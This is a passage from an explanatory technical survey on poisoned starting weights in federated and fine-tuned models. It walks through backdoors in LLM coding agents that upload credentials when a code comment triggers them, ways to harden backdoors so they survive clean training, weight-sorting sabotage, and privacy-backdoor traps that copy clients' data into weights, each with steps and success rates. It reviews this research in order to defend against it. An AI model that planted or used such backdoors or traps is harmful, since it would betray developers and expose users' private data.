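The toy kerb detector from the previous section had the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and output "kerb" when its total was above zero. We can add a backdoor by giving it a fourth input, which is 1 when the yellow sticker is in view and 0 otherwise, with a weight of −10. Without the sticker, the input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives a total of 1.5 and the output "kerb". With the sticker, the total is −8.5 and the detector misses the kerb. In a model like this, the gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input. The fourth input is 0 in every clean picture, so the gradient for its weight is also 0, and the −10 doesn't change however many nights the robot trains on clean pictures.

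Real networks don't keep a separate weight for the trigger. The weights that implement the backdoor also help with ordinary pictures, so clean training changes the backdoor by accident. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works reliably, and let $g$ be the gradient on clean data. After one clean training step of size $\eta$, the loss is approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot \nabla L_b(\theta).$$

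If the two gradients are at right angles, the last term is zero and the clean training step does not affect the backdoor. The step weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposing directions and strengthens it if they point in similar directions.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used this kind of analysis to find that a backdoor is more likely to survive if it is strong at the start and its gradient is compatible with that of clean training. They worked with coding agents, which are language models that fix software by running commands. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker.

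The team then trained the model as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean examples followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for fixing the software. They repeated this with a hardened version of the backdoor. To make it, the attacker trains the backdoored model further before release, using their own clean examples as a stand-in for the developer's data, which they never see. Every ordinary backdoor started at 100%.

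| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary: after fine-tuning | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | Hardened: after fine-tuning | Hardened: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points aren't meaningful. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then left the rest in place. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the backdoor's success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why the rate rose, or whether it would happen again. They cite a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), where reinforcement learning made agents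 better at their tasks but hardly changed the backdoor's success rate.

A 7% success rate is still dangerous if the attacker gets many attempts. If an attacker plants the trigger in 20 places, each with an independent 7% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.93^{20}$, or about 77%.

However, a developer could easily have noticed a problem with the largest model by rerunning a standard software benchmark. The model solved 33.7% of the tasks before the tampering and 6.7% afterwards. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks before the tampering, so their scores could not fall. The 74% is less alarming than it looks because it comes from a model that solved only 9% of the tasks even after all its training. None of these tests involved federated averaging.

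### Continual learning

A network that trains on one task after another tends to lose what it learned first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This should remove backdoors too. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) tested this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* by planting three well-known backdoors in the first of five image tasks. All three stopped working after two or three new tasks.

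They then designed a backdoor to last. The attacker controls the training of a single task, usually the first, and all later training is clean. This is close to the position of an upstream supplier. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker estimates how strongly the network's performance on the task depends on each of its units.
2. They select the top 2% and use 70% or 90% of these, depending on the learning algorithm.
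3. They add a small value to the weights of the chosen units while training the network to respond to the trigger.

The attack relies on the important units barely changing during later training. In one test, 200 important units changed by 0.05 on average over the following tasks, while 200 randomly chosen units changed by 0.36. Different tasks used mostly different units, so later training barely altered the ones that held the backdoor.

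Guo and colleagues tested this attack on two network designs, three image datasets with five or ten tasks each, and six continual-learning algorithms. Most success rates were above 90%, and the lowest was 82.02%. Some of the algorithms limit forgetting by penalising changes to important weights, and others by replaying old examples. The weights moved much further under replay, with an average change of 9.52 for one replay algorithm against 3.93 for one penalty algorithm. The attack's average success on the smaller network was still almost the same for the two kinds, at 90.7% and 90.6%, because the attacker compensated by using more units against replay.

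*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) treats the backdoor as the first task in a sequence and clean fine-tuning as a later one. In this framing, anything that helps a network remember its first task can also help it keep the backdoor. The robot company wants its robots to remember snow through the summer, but the settings that preserve what they learned about snow may also preserve the sticker backdoor.

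It isn't clear how well these results carry over to a fleet. Ten tasks are few compared with years of nightly training, and the experiments used small images and one network at a time. In two of the three datasets, each new task brought new classes, whereas the robots keep seeing the same classes in changing surroundings. This could weaken the backdoor faster, because the robots' networks would keep using and adjusting the same units.

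### Freezing the base model

A company can also freeze most of the base model and let its clients train only the last layers, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did with their sketch classifier. Any tampering in the frozen part is then permanent, but the attack still works only if the new last layers respond to it as the attacker wants.

Freezing prevents a malicious client from teaching the network to recognise a new trigger, but Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's focus* that this stops only the usual methods. They started with a clean base model and made one of ten clients malicious. On four image datasets, four standard triggers worked less than 5% of the time, a more advanced one worked 10% to 31% of the time, and their own attack worked 68.5% to 91.1% of the time.

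The attack succeeded because the frozen layers are the same for everyone and never change, so the attacker has time to study them. The attacker first finds the part of a picture that the network relies on most, then fills it with a pattern that affects the frozen network much as real pictures of the target class do. When the malicious client left after ten passes of training and the honest clients continued for ten more, the success rate fell by only about 5%.

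Defences that compare updates mostly failed here too. FoolsGold, for example, reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other, because coordinated attackers tend to send similar ones. In this test, the honest clients sent similar updates, so FoolsGold reduced their influence and gave the attacker full weight.

Part of this success may come from the trigger pattern itself rather than from a backdoor. The pattern covers the main subject of the picture with features of another class, which could also fool an untampered model, as an ordinary transfer attack does. The team's main comparison gives no success rate for these triggers on an unpoisoned model, so it doesn't show how much the malicious client's training contributed.

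### Sabotage by rearranging the starting weights

A supplier can also alter the starting weights to collect the clients' data, which takes a different design from a backdoor, or to keep the network from learning well. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* that an attacker can keep a network from learning well by changing only the order of its random starting weights.

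The attack works on networks whose units replace negative totals with zero. Suppose a layer has two units with the weights (−0.6, 0.7) and (0.3, −0.4), and a unit in the next layer multiplies their outputs by 0.5 and −0.5. For the input (1, 1), the first two units output 0.1 and 0, and the next unit outputs 0.05. The attacker sorts the first layer's weights into (−0.6, −0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The first unit's total is now −1.0, so it outputs 0, and the second outputs 1.0. The next unit's total is −0.5, so it outputs 0, as it will for every input made of positive numbers. Its gradient is also zero, so training can't make it active again. Sorting only rearranges the weights, so their average and spread don't change.

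Blocking the whole network would be obvious, so Grosse and colleagues left a few units working. This kept accuracy at or below 50% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with a normal accuracy of more than 98%. Accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly more than 50% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and from 65% to about 50% for a small network on CIFAR-10. The attacker has to set the strength of the attack carefully. Ten working units were enough to learn MNIST normally, and under a milder version of the attack, fully connected networks either failed completely or recovered but took longer to train.

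The error during training looked normal enough that a victim might blame something else. The team read answers to 115 programming-forum questions about failing networks. Only four suggested something that could have exposed the attack, and three of those concerned more obvious failures.

Grosse and colleagues didn't test a federated system, but averaging the clients' updates probably wouldn't help. Every client would receive the same dead units, and no client's data would produce a gradient to revive them. A fleet that starts from a pretrained model is at less risk, because the company can measure the model's accuracy before using it. The risk is greater for a company that trains from random weights on a new problem and doesn't know what accuracy to expect. That company could pass sample data through the untrained network and count the units that always output zero, or regenerate the weights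 with software it trusts.

### Inspecting and repairing the starting model

Since filters on updates can't detect an inherited backdoor, a defender has to examine or change the model itself. Pruning does this by passing clean data through the network and removing suspicious units. Li, Wu and Wang call it the most effective of their seven defences, although capping the size of updates did better in both image tests in the table above. After pruning, the backdoor still succeeded 62% to 87% of the time on images and 38% to 71% on news articles. Pruning also might not work against the backdoor that Guo and colleagues hid in the units that matter most for the normal task, because removing those would damage the model.

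More clean training is the easiest repair, and it often works on ordinary backdoors, but it isn't reliable. When Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning their 7-billion-parameter model on the same clean data, the backdoor weakened further but didn't disappear. Guo and colleagues report that their attacks also evade the specialised defences SentiNet, which looks for suspicious regions in the input, and I-BAU, which tries to make the model unlearn its backdoor.

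A company that pretrains its own base model can also blur the labels during pretraining so that the classes are less distinct. Arazzi and colleagues tried this against their malicious client. On pictures of house numbers, a slightly stronger blur reduced the attack's success from 61% to 32% and lowered accuracy only from 93.9% to 93%. The attack kept most of its success in most other settings, and stronger blurring lowered accuracy further.

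A company that downloads its base model can't do this. It can verify a signature on the file, but a signature only proves who published the model, and the publisher may be the attacker. It could also test the model with likely triggers, such as stickers of various colours and shapes, but it would have to guess the right one. The 4 × 4 black square that Guo and colleagues used is one of a huge number of possible patterns, and an attacker can choose something much less obvious.

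## Can a starting model be built to collect the devices' data?

Whoever supplies the starting weights can set them so that training copies private examples into the weights, where the supplier can read them later. Researchers call such weights a privacy backdoor. In simulated federated systems, teams acting as a malicious server have recovered more than half of a client's training texts. In fine-tuning outside federated learning, one team acting as the supplier has recovered dozens of pictures and sentences. Unlike the backdoors in the previous section, a privacy backdoor needs no trigger, and the harm is that the attacker gets pictures that should have stayed on the robot.

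### How one neuron gives away its input

Take a single unit of a network, or neuron. It multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w$, adds a number $b$ called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

Let $L$ be the training error and $g = \partial L / \partial h$ the rate at which it rises with the neuron's output. If the neuron is active, meaning that its total is above zero, the chain rule gives

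$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = g\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g.$$

So the weight gradient is the private input $x$ multiplied by the bias gradient, and dividing by the bias gradient gives $x$.

Suppose a neuron has the weights (1, −1, 2) and the bias 0.5, and a robot trains it on a picture with three pixels, (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). The weighted sum plus the bias is 0.6, so the neuron is active. If $g$ is −0.5, the weight gradient is (−0.10, −0.45, −0.20) and the bias gradient is −0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), which is the picture. The server can do this without the step size, which multiplies both gradients and so cancels out.

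Clients normally average the gradient over a batch of examples, which blurs the result. If a second picture, (0.8, 0.1, 0.6), also activates the neuron and has a $g$ of −1.5, the average weight gradient becomes (−0.65, −0.30, −0.55) and the average bias gradient becomes −1.0. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.65, 0.30, 0.55), which is a quarter of the first picture plus three quarters of the second. With 100 pictures in the batch, the result would usually be too blurred to be useful.

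A malicious server can avoid the blur by changing the neuron before sending it out. If it lowers the bias to −1.0, the first picture's total drops to −0.9, so the neuron outputs zero for that picture and the picture contributes nothing to the gradient. The second picture's total is still positive, at 0.9, so the division recovers that picture exactly. To get the first picture too, the server includes both the original and the changed neuron in the network, with identical connections to the next layer, and subtracts the changed neuron's gradients from the original's. The second picture's contribution cancels, leaving only the first's.

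Fowl and colleagues (2021) built a whole layer of such neurons with identical weights and different biases. The identical weights are a weakness, because a client who looks at the layer will see the same row of numbers over and over.

### Trap weights

*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) describes a less obvious method, called trap weights. For each neuron, the server fills a random half of the weights with random negative numbers and the other half with positive, slightly reduced copies of those numbers. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the negative weights usually outweigh the positive ones and the neuron doesn't activate. Only an unusual picture activates it, and because each neuron has its own random arrangement of weights, different pictures activate different neurons.

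The best reduction was 30% for MNIST's handwritten digits, where most pixels are zero, 5% for CIFAR-10, and 1% for ImageNet photographs. A large photograph needs only a tiny reduction because the effect adds up over its many pixels. A tiny reduction also hides the attack, since the altered weights look almost the same as ordinary random ones.

In a test with 1,000 neurons and batches of 100 ImageNet pictures, the attack's starting weights made 51.4% of the active neurons respond to only one picture, compared with 4.4% for ordinary random weights. The server could extract 45.7% of the batch without error, compared with 21.8% for random weights, so even starting weights that aren't designed for an attack leak data. On film reviews, the attack raised this share from 25.4% to 65.4%, and it recovered every review in batches of 20.

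Taking many training steps before replying to the server didn't always protect the clients. Boenisch and colleagues gave each client 50 CIFAR-10 pictures in five batches. On a simple network, the server recovered 58.4% of them after one training pass and 62.0% after five. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, protected the pictures better, because the server first has to turn the early layers into filters that pass the picture through unchanged, and local training soon disturbs those filters.

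Trap weights have two further problems against a working fleet. First, in the test with several passes, the models that clients received began at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. A robot that tested the new weights on a few labelled pictures before training would detect that they no longer recognised kerbs. Second, the attack mostly fails if the server sees only combined updates. When the team averaged the gradients of 20 batches of 100 digits each, recovery fell from 54.0% to 2%.

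### Traps in a pretrained model

An upstream supplier has a harder task than a server because it sees none of the updates and has to read the stolen data from the finished weights after thousands of training steps. Later training would normally overwrite anything captured early. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes a trap that prevents this by shutting off after one use.

Suppose the trap captures the picture $\hat{x}$ in a training step of size $\eta$. Its total for any later picture $x$ is then

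$$(w \cdot x + b) - \eta\, g\,(\hat{x} \cdot x + 1).$$

Pixel values are never negative, so the last bracket is at least 1. If $g$ is positive and large, the total falls below zero for every later picture. The neuron never becomes active again, so nothing overwrites what it stored.

The supplier makes $g$ large by connecting the trap to the network's output through a very large weight. When the trap fires, its signal outweighs all the others and the network gives an essentially random answer. With $C$ possible labels, that answer is wrong with probability $1 - 1/C$. When it is wrong, training sharply lowers the neuron's output, which closes the trap. For a robot with 20 labels, about 95% of the traps would close. The rest would stay open and accumulate later pictures.

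For example, suppose the toy neuron, with weights (1, −1, 2) and bias −1.0, captures the picture (0.8, 0.1, 0.6). If $\eta g$ is 2, the weights become (−0.6, −1.2, 0.8) and the bias becomes −3.0. No picture can now bring the total above −2.2. Months later, the supplier subtracts the original values and gets (−1.6, −0.2, −1.2) for the weights and −2.0 for the bias. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives the captured picture.

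Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps in a small network and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. They also built traps into two transformers, the design behind most language models. These traps were much more complicated, but they recovered recognisable grey pictures from an image model and near-perfect copies of questions from BERT, a language model. The traps lowered accuracy, and a trap that failed to close could ruin the model. The team reported only runs in which this didn't happen, reasoning that a company would probably notice a failed run and try again with other settings.

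They did not test a federated system, where averaging would probably dilute the captured picture as it does a lone malicious robot's update. If one robot in 100 fills the trap, the shared bias moves only from −1.0 to −1.02, so the trap stays open and the next night's pictures go into it too. However, the supplier could read the finished weights from any robot.

### Loose differential privacy

Differential privacy has a strength setting, written $\varepsilon$. Roughly, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who starts with even odds that a picture was in the training data can become at most 73% sure. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is about 2,981 and the limit rises to 99.97%.

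Developers have accepted such loose settings because the privacy guarantee is calculated for a worst case. Training with differential privacy caps each example's gradient and adds noise. In the worst case, the attacker sees every noisy step, and one weight in the network reacts only to the target example. A real attacker who sees only the finished model should learn far less.

Feng and Tramèr showed that a supplier can build the worst case into the model. They set the weights so that one neuron responded strongly to the target example and not to any other. All of the example's permitted influence then went into that neuron's weights. An attacker who could only query the finished model came close to the theoretical limit. The experiment used image networks with most layers frozen.

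The differential privacy guarantee held, but a company with an untrusted base model should choose $\varepsilon$ as if the worst case will happen. Feng and Tramèr cite a production federated system with an $\varepsilon$ above 8 as an example of a setting that would be unsafe.

### Finding out whether a record was used

Some attackers already have a record and want to know whether a model was trained on it. This is called membership inference. If a hospital fine-tuned a model only on cancer patients, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns their diagnosis.

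Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper, *Privacy Backdoors*, made this easier by tampering with the base model. For image models, they trained the base model to make unusually large errors on the target records. Fine-tuning reduces the errors on targets in the victim's data but leaves the errors on other targets large. For language models, they instead made the base model memorise the targets. Fine-tuning refreshes the model's memory of targets in the victim's data, while its memory of the others fades.

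The table shows the share of training records that the attacker identified while wrongly accusing 1% of the records that were not used.

| Model and target records | Clean base model | Tampered base model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet pictures | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, personal details, LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patient records | 2.4% | 93.3% |

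Tampering hardly changed ordinary accuracy, which on ImageNet was 74.95% with the clean model and 74.79% with the tampered one. The personal details appeared ten times each in the training data, which makes them easier to memorise, so the figures for language models are probably higher than they would be for records that appear only once. None of these tests used federated learning. Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums, short fingerprints of the file, which would expose a tampered re-upload of a well-known model but not a dishonest original publisher.

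### NeuroImprint

The most recent of these attacks, NeuroImprint, again assumes a malicious server. Companies that fine-tune language models across several clients usually freeze the base model and train only a small adapter. In *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid a privacy backdoor in that adapter.

They had to deal with Adam, the standard training method for language models. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. Adam keeps a running average of the past gradients, $m$, and another of their squares, $v$, and moves the weight by

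$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon},$$

where the hats mark a correction for the early steps and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If several texts update the same neuron, the averages mix them in a way the server can't undo, because the client never sends $m$ and $v$.

No mixing occurs if the neuron receives only one gradient. On the first step, $\hat{m}$ is the gradient $g$ and $\hat{v}$ is $g^2$, so the weight moves by about $-\eta$ times the sign of $g$. If the single gradient arrives later, the size of the movement changes by the same factor for all of the neuron's weights, and this factor cancels in the division.

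The drawback is that the server recovers only the sign of each number, so a word with the internal representation (0.3, −0.8, 0.1) comes back as (1, −1, 1). The version for BERT stores 64 numbers per token (a word or part of one), which allows about $10^{19}$ patterns of signs, far more than the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The server can therefore look for the closest match, and it usually finds the right token or one like it. In one medical record, "was admitted" came back as "seemed admitted".

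The attack works as follows:

1. The adapter compresses the representations of all the tokens in a text and joins them into one long list, so that a single neuron receives the whole text.
2. All the neurons in the next layer have the same weights and therefore give a text the same score. Each one responds only to scores in its own narrow band. The server sets the bands in advance with similar public texts, so that a new text is equally likely to land in any of them.
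3. The client trains, and each text updates the neuron for its band.
4. The server subtracts the starting weights, divides, and looks up the tokens.

Shi and colleagues simulated ten clients with 800 texts each and gave the adapter 2,000 of these neurons. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3.2 on news, Wikipedia questions, medical records and school mathematics. The paper's summary gives a recovery rate of 59% to 79%, but the lowest rate in its detailed results is 53.1%, for Qwen 2 on the Wikipedia questions. These rates are plausible, since if 800 texts fall at random into 2,000 bands, the chance that a given text is alone in its band is $(1 - 1/2000)^{799}$, or about 67%.

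The recovered texts varied widely in quality. With plain gradient descent, they were nearly perfect. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, their average similarity in meaning to the originals ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical.

The attack also depends on several conditions that favor the server. In the main tests, the public texts came from the same dataset as the private ones. When the server prepared with Wikipedia questions and the client had medical ones, recovery on GPT-2 fell to 24.5% with plain gradient descent and 46.9% with AdamW, although recovery was much higher for other mismatched pairs. The clients also trained on each text only once.

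The strongest assumption is that the adapter sits at the model's input and uses a special activation function that ordinary adapters don't have. LoRA can be used everywhere else in the model, but Shi and colleagues say it loses too much information to serve as the trap. The malicious adapter takes up about 200 megabytes for Llama 3.2, while the LoRA adapters that Tan and colleagues used on Llama 2 7B would take up about 16. Anyone who inspects the malicious adapter should therefore find it odd. A company that writes the clients' software could easily get such an adapter accepted, but it could also just program the devices to upload the data.

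The explanation of why the trap doesn't disturb the model is less convincing. The adapter adds the same number to every position of the text's representation, and the next step, layer normalisation, subtracts the average, so the addition disappears. But if the addition disappeared completely, changing the neuron's output couldn't change the error, so the gradient would be zero and the neuron would store nothing. Some signal evidently got through in the experiments, perhaps from rounding or from the random dropout of values during training. Qwen 2 and Llama 3.2 use a kind of normalisation that doesn't subtract the average, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The accuracy comparison used GPT-2, where the attack made little difference. Across three ways of dividing the data, accuracy was 83.6% to 85.3% without the attack and 84.2% to 84.5% with it.

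### Does TriShield stop it?

Wei (2026) replied within weeks in *TriShield*, which proposes three steps that a client can take without the server's help. Wei claims that these steps cut recovery to zero without lowering accuracy.

The first step scans the adapter for nearly identical or nearly constant rows and replaces them with fresh random numbers. This is sensible because NeuroImprint needs identical rows, and Shi and colleagues suggest a similar check. The scan would probably miss trap weights, which have no repeated rows.

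The second step runs Adam a few times on public texts before the real training, so that $m$ and $v$ are no longer zero when the first private text arrives. It should do very little against the original attack. A NeuroImprint neuron gets no gradient from a text outside its band, so its $m$ and $v$ stay at zero. The 32 public texts in Wei's tests could change these values for at most 32 of the 2,000 neurons.

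The third step removes everything from the client's update except a few directions that the public texts also produce. This should work well for privacy, since it erases the update to any neuron that no public text activates. However, the recommended setting keeps only about three directions, so the client can report little more than how far to move along each. The fleet would probably learn little that it couldn't already learn from the public texts. Wei's proof that nothing useful is lost assumes that the useful part of the update lies entirely within the retained directions, and that assumption needs testing.

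The experiments don't settle the claim of complete protection without any loss, which needs a full-sized test against the original attack. Wei measured accuracy on only 15 sentences, and it fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of one sentence. The large-scale accuracy figures are projections. In the measured attacks, recovery fell from 100% to 0% for up to 1,024 private texts, but Wei had rebuilt NeuroImprint inside LoRA adapters, which its inventors say is the wrong place for it. Wei also attributes a 72.3% recovery rate on SST-2 to Shi and colleagues, who did not use that dataset. The scan for repeated rows is still worth adopting because it takes little computation.

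### Sending different clients different models

Secure aggregation should prevent most of this, because the server sees only the sum of the updates. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2022) describes a way to bypass it without breaking the cryptography. The server sends different weights to different clients, as Boenisch and colleagues describe it.

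In the two-robot example from the first section, robot 1 contributed (60, 0) and robot 2 contributed (−20, 40), and the server saw only the sum, (40, 40). Suppose the server instead sends robot 2 a version of the network in which the neurons never activate. Robot 2 trains as usual, but its gradient is zero, so it contributes (0, 0). The masks still cancel, and the sum is (60, 0). The server divides this by robot 1's 300 pictures to get robot 1's private update, (0.20, 0). In a fleet of 1,000 robots, the server could recover one robot's update in the same way by sending the inactive network to the other 999.

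In Shi and colleagues' NeuroImprint, the victim receives the working trap, and every other client receives a copy with the biases set so that almost none of its neurons respond. The rest of the model is normal, so the other clients can train without seeing anything unusual. Data recovery stayed about the same with 5 to 25 simulated clients.

Identical weights protect a fleet here, although they make it easier to attack in most of the ways covered so far. If every client could verify that all the others had received the same model, the server couldn't silence some clients' updates to expose the rest. Each client could compute a fingerprint of its weights and compare it with the other clients' or with a public record. Clients can't rely on the server for the fingerprint to compare against, because it could send each client the fingerprint of that client's own version. The clients could also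 make their masks depend on the fingerprint, so that the masks cancel only if all the weights match. Judging from how the attack works, these measures should protect clients, but they still need testing against a server that tries to evade them.

Giving every client the same model wouldn't stop the leak completely. If all ten clients in the NeuroImprint test received the same trap, their 8,000 texts would fall into 2,000 bands, and only about 2% would be alone in a band. The server could respond by placing all its bands across a tenth of the range of scores. About 800 texts would fall there, and the server would recover some 540 of them, as many as before. But these would be fewer than 7% of all the texts, compared with about 67% of one victim's, and the server wouldn't know which client each came from unless the text itself revealed it. The server could repeat the attack in later rounds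 to collect more.

Checking that all clients received the same model also fails if the server controls most of them. A server that runs 99 fake robots alongside one real robot can send them all the same weights, calculate what its 99 contributed, and subtract that from the sum to get the real robot's contribution.

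## What does knowing the starting weights reveal, and can they be hidden?

An attacker who knows a model's weights both before and after training can learn much more about the training data than one who has only the finished model, even if nobody has tampered with the base model. In the clearest laboratory test, an attack rebuilt training pictures only when the attacker knew the starting weights. Hiding those weights would help, but most fleets can't, because the base model is a public download and federated averaging sends the current weights to every client.

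### Why two sets of weights reveal more than one

The toy kerb detector is a single neuron, so one training step changes its weights by a multiple of the picture, as in the previous section. Suppose a step on the picture (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) changes the weights from (2, −1, 0.5) to (2.10, −0.55, 0.70). An attacker who knows both sets of weights subtracts the old from the new and gets (0.10, 0.45, 0.20), which is the picture at half brightness.

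An attacker who knows only the final weights cannot tell which picture was used in training, because any picture could have produced them. For example, the picture (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) would have produced the same final weights if training had started from (1.70, −0.60, 0.40).

A real model trains on many pictures over many steps, so the change in its weights mixes all of them. If the weights don't move far, the change is roughly

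$$\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}} \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\, \nabla_\theta f(\theta_{\text{before}}, x_i),$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is a training picture and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly that picture pulled on the weights. An attacker who knows both sets of weights can search for pictures and pulls that make the two sides match.

The approximation becomes exact for certain infinitely wide networks, which researchers study with a tool called the neural tangent kernel. Loo and colleagues developed an attack that reconstructs the private data used to fine-tune a model, but Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Prior, No Leakage* that its guarantee assumes an infinitely wide network and data that lie exactly on a sphere. A robot's network and photographs meet neither condition, so the company can't use the guarantee to determine how much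 its own robots would leak.

### Rebuilding one missing picture

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows every training example except one, has the finished weights, and knows the training procedure with all its settings. The attacker tries to rebuild the missing example.

For some models, an attacker who knows every training example but one can easily work out the last, whatever the starting weights. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of ten patients as 52, so their ages total 520. Anyone who knows that nine of the ages add up to 460 can subtract to find that the tenth patient is 60. Balle and colleagues show that similar reasoning works for logistic regression and related models, which have a single best set of weights that training reaches from any start. At those weights, the gradients of all the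 examples add up to zero, apart from a known correction if the developer penalises large weights, so the attacker can compute the missing gradient from the others.

A neural network can end up at many different sets of weights, and the start influences which one. The team therefore attacked networks by trial and error:

1. The attacker collects thousands of other pictures. For each one, they train a practice model on the known data plus that picture.
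2. They train a second network, the reconstructor, to take a practice model's weights as input and output the picture that went into it.
3. They feed the real model's weights to the reconstructor.

The team trained each handwritten-digit model on 10,000 known MNIST digits and one secret digit, and repeated the attack for 1,000 secret digits. They measured the average squared difference between the pixels of the secret picture and its reconstruction. For comparison, they measured how close the attacker could get by picking the most similar picture the attacker already had.

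| Dataset | Starting weights known | Starting weights unknown | Most similar picture already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0041–0.0089 | 0.0691–0.0695 | 0.0232 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0049 | 0.0931 | 0.0291 |

The MNIST ranges cover four combinations of training settings. When the starting weights were unknown, the reconstructions were about three times worse than picking a similar picture. One sentence in the paper's appendix swaps the known and unknown conditions, but its tables agree with each other.

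The team then tried harder to make the attack work without the starting weights, training 5 million practice models with 500 different random starts for each of 10,000 digits, but the error didn't improve. They also tried the easier task of telling whether one particular digit had been in the training data. The errors on that digit perfectly separated the models that had seen it from those that hadn't when all the models shared a start, but the two groups overlapped almost completely when each model had its own.

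The likely reason is that one picture among 10,000 shifts the weights only slightly, while a new random start shifts them a lot. The tests are good evidence that an unknown random start hides a lot, but they don't prove that no attack could work without the starting weights, since the second test measured only the model's error on a single digit.

### How realistic is this attacker?

Balle and colleagues call their own attacker unrealistic, but they chose it because a defence that stops such a strong attacker also stops weaker ones. If 1,000 robots had 100 pictures each, the attacker would need to know 99,999 of the 100,000 pictures to rebuild the last one. They expect rebuilding several unknown examples at once to be substantially harder.

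The networks were also small and not very good. The CIFAR-10 models had about 55,000 weights and classified only about 40% of pictures correctly. When the team switched these models to ReLU units, which are very common, the attack's error rose to 0.0324 and it no longer beat the most similar picture. The attacker also needed about 8,000 practice models before the MNIST reconstructions beat the most similar picture on average.

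However, the attack still worked on CIFAR-10 when the number of known pictures rose from 5,000 to 50,000. It also worked when the attacker had only the model's raw scores for each label, on 200 test pictures for MNIST (error 0.0110) and 500 for CIFAR-10 (error 0.0198). An attacker who knows the starting weights may therefore not need the finished weights.

The most relevant test for a robot fleet used a trained model as its starting point. The team first trained a network on 10,000 digits until it was more than 92% accurate, then trained it further on new data and attacked the result. The attacker knew the weights at the start of this second stage, but the reconstructions were noticeably worse than when training started from random weights. A model that already works well has less to learn from each new picture, so the picture probably leaves a weaker trace in the weights. A pretrained base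 model may therefore give the robots some protection even though its weights are public.

None of these experiments used federated learning. In a federated fleet, the server and the clients know the starting weights of every round they take part in, so only an outsider might be stopped by not knowing them.

Differential privacy helps against all of them. In its strictest form, Balle and colleagues prove that

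$$P(\text{reconstruction succeeds}) \le \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\kappa$ is the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the model. At $\varepsilon = 8$, an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a picture could succeed at most 0.3% of the time. If the attacker has already narrowed the picture down to two candidates, $\kappa$ is one half and the limit is useless. This is why a setting that the previous section called too loose for hiding whether a record was used can still prevent an attacker from rebuilding an unknown picture. In the team's tests, training with a large $\varepsilon$ stopped the attack at almost no cost in accuracy.

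### Are the final weights ever enough?

An attack by Haim and colleagues seems to contradict all this, because it recovers training pictures from the final weights alone. It relies on a mathematical result about certain networks that train for a very long time. Up to scale, their weights approach

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla_\theta \big[y_i\, f(\theta, x_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the picture's label, and $\lambda_i$ is zero except for the pictures that the network finds hardest to classify. The starting weights don't appear in this equation because their contribution becomes negligible as the weights grow. The attacker searches for pictures that satisfy it.

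Refael and colleagues prove that many false sets of pictures also satisfy the equation. For example, the attacker could replace a two-pixel training picture, (0.4, 0.6), with (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), each with half the original $\lambda$. The weighted sum stays the same, so the equation still holds as long as both new pictures activate the same neurons as the original. The attacker can't tell which set is real. Merging two similar pictures into one works for the same reason.

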